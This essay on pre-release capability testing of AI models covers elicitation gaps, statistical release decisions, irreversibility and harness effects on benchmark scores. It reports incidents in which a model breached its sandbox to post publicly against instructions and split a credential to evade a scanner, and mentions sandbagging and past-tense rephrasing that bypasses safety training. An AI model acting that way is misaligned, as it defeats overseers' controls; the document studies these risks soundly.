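# Releasing an AI system before its capabilities are known: the risk, the gaps in testing, and the evidence that would justify release

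## What a capability test before release measures

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests what the model can do. Some tests measure usefulness, such as how well the model writes software or answers graduate-level science questions. Others look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's computers or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed.

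Developers have to test a general-purpose model to find out what it can do, because they don't program its abilities directly. They train it on enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and they cannot always predict what abilities will result.

### Model and system

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. People use systems, which combine one or more models with a chat window, web access, filters and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with an interface and tools. The harness is the part of a system's software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task.

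Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a language model narrowly, as only the function that takes a list of tokens (word fragments) and gives a score to every possible next token. They count everything else, including the procedure that picks a token from those scores, as part of the "background conditions" of a test. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, but it affects which abilities are attributed to the model. For example, if a filter catches every harmful output before a user sees it, the system of model plus filter cannot deliver harmful output, but the model still has the ability to produce it, which the filter masks.

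*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from FAR.AI, argues for testing both the bare model, to learn how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed, and the protected product, to learn whether the safeguards work. The test format also affects the results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, which is a reason to distrust a score from the bare model when customers will get an agent that acts on their behalf.

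### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do under some feasible way of using it, whether or not it does so by default. A propensity is what the system tends to do when nobody is trying to elicit a particular behaviour. One model might be able to break into a corporate network but decline whenever a user asks it to, while another might attempt the break-in on request but lack the skill to succeed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that proving a system can complete a task reveals little about when the system will attempt it.

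People most often confuse capability with propensity when a model refuses a task. Developers commonly train models to refuse by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that this training leaves most underlying abilities alone: it changes the model little compared with earlier training, a small amount of further training undoes it, and a well-chosen prompt gets around it. The training changes how often the model attempts the harmful task. A refusal is therefore evidence about propensity but almost none about capability, so testers who want to measure capability often use a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals.

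### Having an ability

Setting an AI system a task once and marking its answer doesn't establish whether it can do the task. Harding and Sharadin explain why, and their reasons are relevant to every test of a dangerous ability.

The simplest problem is that a system can answer correctly by luck. A program that picks every token at random will very occasionally print the right answer to an arithmetic question, but that doesn't show it can do arithmetic. To demonstrate an ability, a system has to succeed reliably across many instances of a task. How reliably depends on what is at stake, since for some harms even a single success is a concern.

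The circumstances of a capability test are hard to account for because language models are very sensitive to them. A person who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may fail in a badly lit room but still have the skill. Similarly, a model that fails a test may succeed with a different prompt, a few worked examples, or another way of picking tokens, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

A model can also pass a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. If a user tells a model to print 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is not evidence that the model can add. The same problem occurs on a larger scale when a model has memorised a published test during training.

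Their definition answers all three. A model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions under which, across instances of the task, its output reliably succeeds when that output is best explained as directed at the task. They call this "trying", but do not claim that the model has intentions. They suggest checking for it by changing the input. The output should change if the difference matters to the task (24 in place of 23) and stay the same if it does not ("the sum of" in place of a plus sign). The tester then discards the runs that were not attempts and scores the rest.

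Performance is what a system did in a given run, which anyone can read from a log. Ability, on this account, is what the system would do in runs that count as attempts, under the most favourable conditions that exist. A tester can therefore confirm an ability by finding one set of conditions that brings it out, but ruling it out requires knowing that no such set exists, and there are too many possible prompts, tools and budgets to try them all.

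Harding and Sharadin acknowledge an awkward case for the account. Suppose training made a model incapable of ever attempting some harm, whatever the prompt. Under the definition, the model might still count as having the ability, because it could remain true that it would succeed if it tried. They call the case hypothetical for now and sketch an amendment that counts only actions with some real probability of occurring. The problem is minor for testing before release, since a developer would first have to establish that no prompt can get the model to attempt the harm.

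### One evaluation in four steps

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. A simulated network intrusion shows what each involves.

1. Name the harm, in a form that someone could measure. "Cyberattacks" is too vague. A usable version might be the share of attempted break-ins in which an unskilled user of the released system gets away with a company's confidential data.

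2. Build a proxy task, a safe stand-in for the harm. One such task, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes, is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The model has to reach a protected internal database and extract sensitive data from it. On the way it must survey the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. The whole attack takes 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, and the score records how many milestones a run reaches, so that partial progress counts.

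3. Elicit, which means making a serious effort to get the model's best performance. In The Last Ones the model works as an agent, alternating between written reasoning and actions, with Kali Linux (an operating system that comes with security-testing tools) and further specialised software at its disposal. The testers make five independent runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and the harness condenses earlier work so that a long run does not overflow the model's working memory.

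4. Extrapolate from the proxy back to the harm. A run that stalls at the sixth milestone of a simulated network has to become an estimate about real companies.

Extrapolation from the test to real attacks gets the least attention, though the conclusions depend heavily on it. As a rough calculation, if each of 32 steps succeeded independently 95% of the time, the whole chain would succeed in about 19% of runs. At 99% per step, it would succeed in about 72%. A modest difference between the simulation and a real network, or between the testers' harness and an attacker's, could therefore change the success rate from one figure to the other. The real rate could also be lower than the tested one if real companies have defenders who notice an intruder and the simulation has none.

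Elicitation has to cover two dangers that Redwood Research distinguishes. First, a person may get dangerous performance out of the model with better prompts, tools or further training. Second, inputs the model receives after release may trigger behaviour that the test did not, including behaviour the model withheld during the test. A team of skilled attackers can simulate the first danger, but it is much harder to simulate a model that behaves differently after release.

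### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The logic of "some conditions" can be put as an inequality. Let s(B) be the model's score on the proxy task under conditions B, where B bundles together the prompt, the tools, the budget and any further training. Let T be the conditions that the testers tried, and F all the conditions that somebody could feasibly arrange after release. If T is part of F, then

max s(B) over T ≤ max s(B) over F.

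The best score that testers find in a capability test is a lower bound on what the model can do. More testing can raise that score, but it never lowers the model's actual capability.

Justifying a release on the ground that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires an upper bound on its capability that lies below the level of danger. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how particular models will score on the measure of harm in a particular deployment. A test result alone does not establish that bound, which also requires an argument about the conditions that the testers did not try.

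In the intrusion example, one run that reaches the database shows that the model can break into that network, provided the success is genuine and not the result of, for example, memorising a published walkthrough. Five failed runs are much weaker evidence that it can't. Even with nothing changed between runs, a model with a true success rate of 45% would fail five times in a row about one time in twenty. That calculation covers only sampling error under a single set of conditions and doesn't account for better prompts or larger budgets. The difference between the capabilities a test elicited and those users could elicit later is known as the elicitation gap.

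A model's failure on a test is still some evidence that it lacks the ability, and that evidence is stronger if the test was likely to expose the ability had it been there. Suppose testers start out thinking it as likely as not that the model has the ability, and that their test never reports an ability that is absent. If the test would expose a real ability 60% of the time, a failure lowers their estimate from 50% to about 29%. If it would do so 95% of the time, the estimate falls to about 5%. But nobody knows how likely their test was to expose the ability. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) states that the field has no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" and no way to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities through evaluations.

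Redwood Research is more hopeful about testing for human attackers. If a developer hires 100 full-time contractors to attack with the model, and they outnumber and outclass the lone terrorists it is worried about, their best result plausibly exceeds what those terrorists could achieve. People know how to compare labour and skill in this way, but the comparison holds only while the deployment stays fixed. Redwood Research also doubts that any developer could field a team to stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. The two positions are compatible. An upper bound is possible against a named adversary in a fixed setting, and its strength depends on the argument for that comparison, which belongs in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

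### Where the test falls in a system's life

Bengio and colleagues divide development into six stages. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train a model on it for weeks or months. They post-train the model to refine it for particular uses, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then integrate the model into a system, deploy the system, and continue to monitor and update it.

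A release test takes place before outside customers get access to a model, but the company may already be using the model for its own work. The leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. A test timed for public release cannot prevent harm that internal use causes before then.

After the test, developers fine-tune the model again, connect it to new data and change the software around it. If the company runs the model on its own servers and keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the model) secure, it can repeat the tests as elicitation methods improve, and tighten access if the results worsen. Redwood Research recommends such periodic re-testing. A company that publishes the weights cannot tighten access later, because it cannot recall them, and anyone who downloads them can strip out safeguards or train the model further. The set F in the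 inequality above is therefore much larger for such a release, so the same test score supports a weaker conclusion.

### The evaluation gap

Performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap" and trace it to three limitations. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. On a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, good scores do not guarantee good behaviour in use. Third, testers cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get past some models' safety training.

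Capability tests often overstate how well a system will handle messy real work, and they can also miss a dangerous ability. The field evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite is mostly about everyday reliability. In one study, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In another, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. As evidence that tests could miss a dangerous ability, Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed during tests, and the growing number of models that can tell a test from real use.

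In November 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models, had already used a similar phrase, "evals gap", more narrowly, to mean that rigorous claims about safety would need more and better evaluations than existed. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, referred to "high impact capabilities" that nobody had yet specified, so evaluators had to guess which tests would identify them. People Apollo Research spoke to informally at developers, government institutes and other testing organisations agreed that existing tests were spot checks that covered only a few of the ways each kind of harm could come about. Apollo Research expected the gap to grow, because a more capable model can do more things and each takes longer to test.

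Apollo Research also thought that more money, people and time could close the gap. Its more recent statements are less optimistic. On 30 September 2026 it reported that its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) were degrading. The next day it argued that outside evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify the claims that would support a safety case about such systems.

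## Why a wide range of possible abilities is a reason to investigate first

Test scores show the minimum a new model can do, but they rarely show how much more it could do with better prompts or tools. The developer still has to decide whether to release it. One view is that the developer should investigate the model before trusting it.

1. Before anyone has tested a new model, the abilities it might plausibly have include some that could do serious harm.
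2. If the model has one of them, releasing it would cost far more than the release is worth, and some of the harm could not be undone.
3. Investigation can find such an ability often enough to change the decision.
4. The investigation, with the delay it brings, costs less than the mistakes it prevents, and releasing the model is not a cheaper way to learn the same thing.
5. So the developer should investigate first, and release the model only if the results make danger unlikely enough.

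Each premise can be false of a particular system. The first is false of a spam filter, for example, since we don't need lengthy testing to know that a spam filter can't design a virus. The first premise is much more plausible for a general-purpose model, because its developers cannot always predict what training will produce.

### Spread as well as average

Suppose testers score a model's skill at a harmful task, a model becomes dangerous at 100, and their best estimate for a new model is 80. Whether 80 is reassuring depends on how far off the estimate could be. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 5, the danger level is four standard deviations above the estimate, and the chance that the model exceeds it is about 0.003%. If the standard deviation is 20, the danger level is one standard deviation above the estimate, and the chance is about 16%. The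 model is roughly 5,000 times as likely to be dangerous with the larger standard deviation, even though the best estimate is the same.

The range can also be wide because there are many different abilities that could be dangerous. If a model has a 1% chance of having each of 20 dangerous abilities, and the chances are independent, it has about an 18% chance of having at least one. Assuming independence probably overstates the figure, because improvement in a general skill, such as planning, tends to raise many abilities together.

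A wider spread raises the chance of danger only for models that look safe on the best estimate, which are the ones a developer is likely to want to release. If the best estimate were 120, already past the danger level, widening the error from 5 to 20 would lower the chance of danger from nearly 100% to 84%. These figures assume a normal curve for convenience. That curve makes large errors very rare, and nobody has shown that they are that rare in estimates of AI abilities.

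### A release decision with numbers

Premises 2 to 4 are about quantities, so this example uses illustrative numbers. A developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. Releasing the model brings a benefit of 10. If the model is dangerous, release also causes a loss of 400. Not releasing it is worth 0.

Releasing now is worth 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10 on average. If the only options were to release the model now or keep it back, the developer should keep it back, even though it is 95% likely to be harmless. Release breaks even when the chance of danger is 10/400, or 2.5%. On the scale above, with a best estimate of 80, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10.

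The developer could instead run a test that costs 1, catches a dangerous ability 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and release the model only if it passes. There is a 4% chance that the model is dangerous and the test catches it, a 1% chance that it is dangerous and the test misses it, and a 95% chance that it is harmless. This policy is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.01 × 400 − 1 = +4.6, so release is worthwhile with the test, though it wasn't without it.

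A weaker test doesn't lower the risk enough to justify release. If it catches the ability only 30% of the time, 98.5 of every 100 such models pass, and 3.5 of those are dangerous. A model that passes therefore has a 3.6% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 2.5% break-even, so releasing it is still a mistake.

The share of dangerous models that a test catches is its sensitivity, and the level at which a pass starts to justify release can be calculated. Write p for the chance of danger before the test and q for the sensitivity. The chance of danger after a pass is

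p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

Setting this equal to 2.5% with p = 5% gives q ≈ 51%. To also justify its cost of 1, the test needs a sensitivity of about 56%. The required sensitivity rises with the initial uncertainty. For the model with a 16% chance of being dangerous, a pass justifies release only if the test catches about 86% of dangerous models. A wide range of possible abilities is therefore a reason both to test and to use a more sensitive test.

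Testing first does not always win. With G for the benefit of release, L for the loss and c for the cost of testing, testing first beats releasing at once by

pq(L − G) − c.

The first term is the expected loss that the test prevents, minus the benefit lost when the developer withholds a dangerous model. If the prevented loss is smaller and testing costs more, the result can change sign. The table uses the same 5% chance of danger and the same 80% test.

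| Loss if dangerous | Cost of testing | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | −10 | +4.6 |
| 400 | 4 | −10 | +1.6 |
| 100 | 1 | +5 | +7.6 |
| 100 | 4 | +5 | +4.6 |

Releasing now is better only in the last row, where the developer can recover from most of the harm and testing uses up 40% of the benefit. Changing only one of these factors isn't enough.

The 5% chance of danger is the least certain number here, since nobody can look it up, but the policy doesn't depend much on its exact value. With a loss of 400, a testing cost of 1 and an 80% test, testing first and releasing after a pass is the best of the three options for any initial chance of danger between about 0.3% and 10%. Below that range the test isn't worth running, and above it a pass doesn't lower the chance of danger enough to justify release. Assuming no false alarms also makes fairly little difference. If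 the test wrongly flagged a tenth of harmless models, the policy's expected value would fall by a further 0.95.

The test's sensitivity matters more and is just as hard to measure, because it depends on how well the testers elicit what the model can do. A developer that doesn't know whether its test catches 30% or 80% of dangerous models can't tell whether a pass justifies release.

### Harm that cannot be undone

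The second premise is that some of the harm is irreversible. Economists worked out why that matters in the 1970s, in work on forests and wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a piece of land now or later, cannot restore it afterwards, and will learn more about its value with time. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average outcomes.

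Suppose a project earns 5 in its first year, then either earns 30 or loses 20 in its second, with equal chances, and nobody can stop it once it has started. Starting now is worth 5 + 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 10, so a planner who looks only at the averages would start now. But if the planner will know by the second year which outcome is coming, waiting is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, because the planner can then start the project only if it will earn money. Waiting gives up the first year's 5 but avoids an expected loss of 10. Arrow and Fisher called this correction the quasi-option value.

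The effect is a reason to count the value of waiting, but going ahead can still be right. If the same project earned 12 in its first year, starting at once would be worth 17, more than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stressed this point in reply to critics in *Quasi-Option Value*. They quoted the original 1974 article, in which irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action and the planner then weighs them against the costs in the usual way. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

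Waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and is still free to act on it, two conditions that Fisher (1997) set out together in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, concludes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A developer that postpones a release by three months and runs no informative test in that time has lost three months and learned nothing. If a developer publishes a model's weights on Monday and gets good test results on Friday, it can no longer use that information to decide whether to release the model.

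Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied the idea to AI. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt when its gain today exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, which depends on how likely the disaster is, how likely the sector is to be stuck, and how much it would lose. As time passes without a disaster, a planner becomes more confident that the technology is safe, and more sectors adopt it. Adoption should be gradual even if the planner is risk-neutral. The faster the technology grows, the more slowly it should generally be adopted, at least after an early period, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more powerful technology would do more damage.

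How much harm a developer can prevent after release depends on how it released the model. If a company can still withdraw access and does so after a quarter of the harm has occurred, the loss of 400 in the example falls to 100. A company that has published the weights cannot withdraw them, so *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which models release decisions, adds a one-time penalty to open-weight release.

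Withdrawing access stops further use, but it doesn't retrieve what the model has already produced. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small example. OpenAI was testing an internal model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had told the model to post results only to Slack, its internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet, then posted its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and built it into their own record entries. The method was a harmless training trick, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted working attack code.

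### Learning from use

Many people who accept all of the above still think that developers should release early, because they can learn things from a system's use that they can't learn from tests. OpenAI makes this case in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 statement of principles. The company says it used to expect human-level AI to arrive as a sudden jump, which made it sensible to treat existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for, as it did when it initially withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from people's use of the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

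OpenAI's 2026 account of the long-running model is good evidence for this view, because the company's existing tests had not captured behaviour that appeared in limited internal use. In one incident, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them at runtime, so the scanner never read the whole credential. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews a whole course of action, whereas earlier controls had checked one step at a time. It then restored limited access.

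Economic reasoning can also favour early use. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) notes that Acemoglu and Lensman assume society learns about harms as time passes, which he calls "lab learning". He compares this with learning by doing, in which harms show up only if people use the technology. Learning by doing favours faster adoption if adoption is reversible. If it is irreversible, the result depends on the planner's initial view. An optimist should slow down, while a pessimist who would otherwise have refused may have reason to allow limited adoption. Gans also thinks that a laboratory can find only a technology's direct effects, and may miss those that emerge once people change their behaviour in response.

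His model can be run on the numbers above. Suppose that full release for one period reveals for certain whether the model is harmful, that the developer can then withdraw it, and that benefits in the second period count for 90% of those in the first. Writing δ for that 0.9, release is worth

G − pL + δ(1 − p)G,

where the last term is the benefit of carrying on if the model turns out to be harmless. This is positive when p is below (1 + δ)G / (L + δG). (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own expression for the payoff gives a plus.) With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 400, the acceptable chance of danger rises from 2.5% to about 4.6%. So learning from use nearly doubles the risk that is worth taking, but a release with a 5% chance of danger still loses 1.45 on average. If the loss is 100, the acceptable chance rises from 10% to about 17%, and early release looks good.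 And the calculation is generous to early release, since it assumes that one period of use reveals everything.

Fisher and Hanemann had already narrowed the dispute to two factual questions: whether going ahead is the only way to get the information, and how far one must go to get it. They give offshore oil as an example where it is the only way. Nobody can be sure how much oil is under the California coast without drilling, but a few exploratory wells will settle it. They contrast this with a forest that may contain medicinal plants, where biologists can do the research without anyone clearing the land.

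Questions about AI divide in the same way. Without releasing a model, testers can study whether it can break into a simulated company network, but not how millions of people will come to rely on it. OpenAI's episode was the equivalent of an exploratory well. The company learned from limited, monitored use by its own staff, with access it could pause, and concluded that testing before deployment remained essential. The 2025 statement likewise allows for deployment limited to constrained settings or trusted users when risks are high. Iterative deployment of this kind is a form of investigation, and it gives little support to releasing an untested model to everyone.

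David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widely used that changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma is a reason to keep the early steps small, since a small deployment can produce information while the technology is still easy to change. The dilemma is also often used to argue that tests come too early to be informative.

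### Delay and rivals

Delay also causes losses. A model that could help doctors or programmers helps nobody while it waits, and the losses can be irreversible, since a patient who dies during the delay doesn't benefit from the later release. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy, where postponing action avoids spending that cannot be recovered but allows warming that cannot be reversed. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) argues that investors should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. In the main example above, the 80% test is worth 5.6 before subtracting the losses from testing and delay. The test can therefore be worthwhile even if it uses up more than half of the benefit of release, but not if those losses exceed 5.6.

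A pause can also come at the wrong time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development rather than delays to release, but the same trade-off applies. Safety research may go faster with stronger models, and what researchers learn about today's model becomes less useful as models change. If half the knowledge remains useful after each step up in capability, only a quarter does after two steps. But postponing the research leaves earlier models unprotected. Learning first is best when research is equally productive throughout and all its results carry over.

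The objection is stronger if a competitor will release something similar next month, because the developer may then lose the market by holding its model back, without preventing any harm. Commey considers the effect separately for each group that might use the model, since withholding delays only those who cannot get a substitute. A state agency or a criminal organisation may be able to steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software usually can't. Restriction could therefore delay defenders longer than the attackers it is aimed at.

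To explore his model, Commey assumes in his baseline that well-resourced attackers obtain a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43 years. After one year under restriction, an attacker would then have a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender a 50% chance. Immediate release would therefore raise the attacker's chance of access by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50. But a third group, opportunists with few resources, would have almost no access otherwise, so release adds nearly the full capability for them. Commey therefore doesn't conclude in favour of release. He finds that each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, is best under some assumptions.

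People who argue that rivals "will release it anyway" tend to forget that a rival's release also reduces the benefit the developer's own release would add. Suppose that a rival's model would bring about three quarters of both the harm and the benefit whatever the developer does. The loss that the developer's release adds falls from 400 to 100, and the added benefit falls from 10 to 2.5, so the break-even chance of danger is still 2.5%. Rivals strengthen the case for release only to the extent that their models would produce a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Commey's comparison of attackers with defenders describes one way that could happen, but whether it does has to be established case by case.

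The calculation is different for the company, because it earns the revenue and bears only part of the damage. If it bears a tenth of the 400, it breaks even at a 25% chance of danger, ten times the break-even level for society. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same pattern across an economy, with private firms liable to adopt a risky technology too fast. So a developer's sincere view that it cannot wait is weak evidence that society can't. A company that tests carefully while its rivals do not will still be at a competitive disadvantage. That is a reason for common rules on testing, but it doesn't make testing less valuable.

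### Safety as a property of the setting

Other critics think that people who test the model are looking for danger in the wrong place. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model's safety depends mostly on the context in which people use it. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment. The malicious part isn't in the text the model drafts, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask is general biology, and the hard steps, such as obtaining materials and growing cells without killing them, happen in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can misuse.

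They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, in places such as email scanners, and that the risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing tools already allow. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, and they limit the argument mainly to misuse.

Much of this is right, and it corrects the calculation above. The loss of 400 depends on who gets the model, what they could do without it, and what defences are in place, so a tester can't determine it by examining the model alone. A developer that finds a dangerous ability has learned how large the loss might be in a given setting, but it still has to study that setting.

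But the same reasoning leaves a role for tests. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teaming (attempts by testers to make a model do harm) to serve as early warning. If models can now automate a whole cyberattack, from finding a target to hiding the traces, defenders need to know. The Last Ones, the simulated network intrusion described earlier, is a test of roughly this kind. Early warning is most useful before attackers have the model, so their proposal is partly an argument for investigating first. They also argue that outsiders should do the testing, because a developer that built the best possible attack tools around its model might have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something people could use for hacking, and would rather not find out.

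Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest for models that act on their own over long periods, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. In the contest OpenAI described, earlier models did not find a way through the sandbox and gave up on the public submission, while the new model kept looking until it found a way through. The difference in outcome came largely from the model's ability and persistence. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes the moderate position that some safety measures work best at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. That seems correct, and it means that deciding about release requires testing at more than one level.

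### The impossibility of proving absence

The last objection is that testing is useful but the standard of proof is impossible to meet. Testers can never try every prompt, so a developer that had to show a model was not dangerous before releasing it could never release anything. Such a rule would be useless because it would block a harmless translation model as firmly as a dangerous one.

The objection defeats a demand for proof, but the argument at the start of this section doesn't require proof. In the example, release becomes worthwhile when the chance of danger falls below 2.5%, and an 80% test lowers it to about 1% even though it misses one dangerous model in five. Three tests that each catch 30% of dangerous models would together lower the chance to 1.8% if they miss for unrelated reasons. Tests that share a blind spot would lower it much less. Even with unrelated misses, one good test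 is better, because three tests at a cost of 1 each would use up slightly more than the whole gain.

The standard would not block every release. Weak models can meet it easily, and it becomes more demanding as models approach the danger level. On the earlier scale, a model with a best estimate of 40 and a standard deviation of 20 has about a 0.1% chance of exceeding the danger level of 100, which is too low to justify the full test. In March 2024, TIME described real tests of this kind by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gave models tools, good prompts and extra training to see whether they could copy themselves and survive on the internet unaided. If a model with those advantages was still far from succeeding, METR was relatively confident that it could not succeed after release, even if someone made it slightly more powerful. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, expected that confidence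 to shrink as models improved.

A better version of the objection is that nobody knows how sensitive their own test is. This problem remains whatever break-even point is chosen, so a developer has to give evidence for the quality of the test as well as for its result, for instance by checking whether the test finds abilities that the testers know are there.

Without such evidence, the decision depends largely on which side has to prove its case. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, criticised the company's 2025 statement for subtly favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Like the demand for proof of safety, this standard is flawed because it requires certainty from one side. If the loss would be forty times the benefit, a 3% chance of danger is enough to make release a mistake, but evidence of a 3%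 chance will never be incontrovertible evidence of danger. If the developer cannot show that its test is good enough to bring the chance below that level, it can build a better test, or reduce the possible loss by restricting who gets the model and what they can do with it.

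## How prompts, tools, budgets and further training change what a test finds

A developer can make a capability test more sensitive by improving the prompt, giving the model better tools, allowing it more attempts and computing power, training it further, or removing its refusals. People can do the same things after the model's release, which creates the elicitation gap. Any customer can rewrite a prompt or pay for more attempts, but further training changes the model's weights, so it requires the developer's cooperation or a copy of the weights.

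### Prompts

A new prompt changes only the text that goes into the model. AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI confirmed the first solution to a problem on its list of unsolved mathematics problems. Two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro with a prompting method they had developed on other open problems. One success doesn't show how much the prompts contributed, because a plainer request might also have worked.

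Older research puts numbers on the effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on improvements that people make after a model's main training, and put them on a common scale. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C, add the improvement, and measure the new score. Then estimate C′, the computing needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is

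C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

Showing a model a few solved examples produced a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, and smaller gains on other benchmarks. Asking it to reason step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, though the longer answers cost about ten times as much to generate. OpenAI now trains its models to reason before they answer, so adding that instruction to a current model should produce a much smaller gain.

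Wording still matters. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of industry practice, recommends that testers ask the same question in several ways, so that they don't mistake a failure caused by one phrasing for a lack of knowledge.

### Tools and harness

A comparison from September 2026 shows how much a model's score can depend on what the harness lets it remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the new model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

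ARC Prize tested Astra on the same games in two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. In the first, called Standard, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. In the second, called Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed the record when it grew too long (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
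|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best result in its harness, and the two come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference between the headline scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

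ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because it came from the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Astra's 99.9% came from the adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so that score reflects OpenAI's software as well as the model. News reports, including TNW's, had compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, where the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

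A tester looking for dangerous abilities needs the higher figure. If the games represented a harmful task, 62.7% would badly understate what a customer could do with Astra. The customer wouldn't need special skill to do this, since OpenAI already uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

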